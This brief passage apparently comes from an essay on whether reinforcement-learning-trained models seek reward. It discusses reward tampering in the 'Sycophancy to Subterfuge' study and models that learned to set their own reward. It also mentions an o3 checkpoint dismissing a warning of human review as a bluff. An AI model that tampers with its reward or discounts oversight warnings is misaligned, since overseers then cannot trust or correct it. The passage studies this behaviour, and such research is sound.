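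In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a model had the opportunity to tamper with its reward but rarely did, which counts somewhat against the critics. But that was an older model that had never experienced the results of tampering. Africa and Ting's models learned to use a perfectly reliable way to set their reward, but they could have learned this without wanting reward. The honest test that Redwood Research proposes would be more direct if run on a capable model trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning. Such a model might not believe the offer, though, since the o3 checkpoint sometimes dismissed a warning of human review as a bluff.
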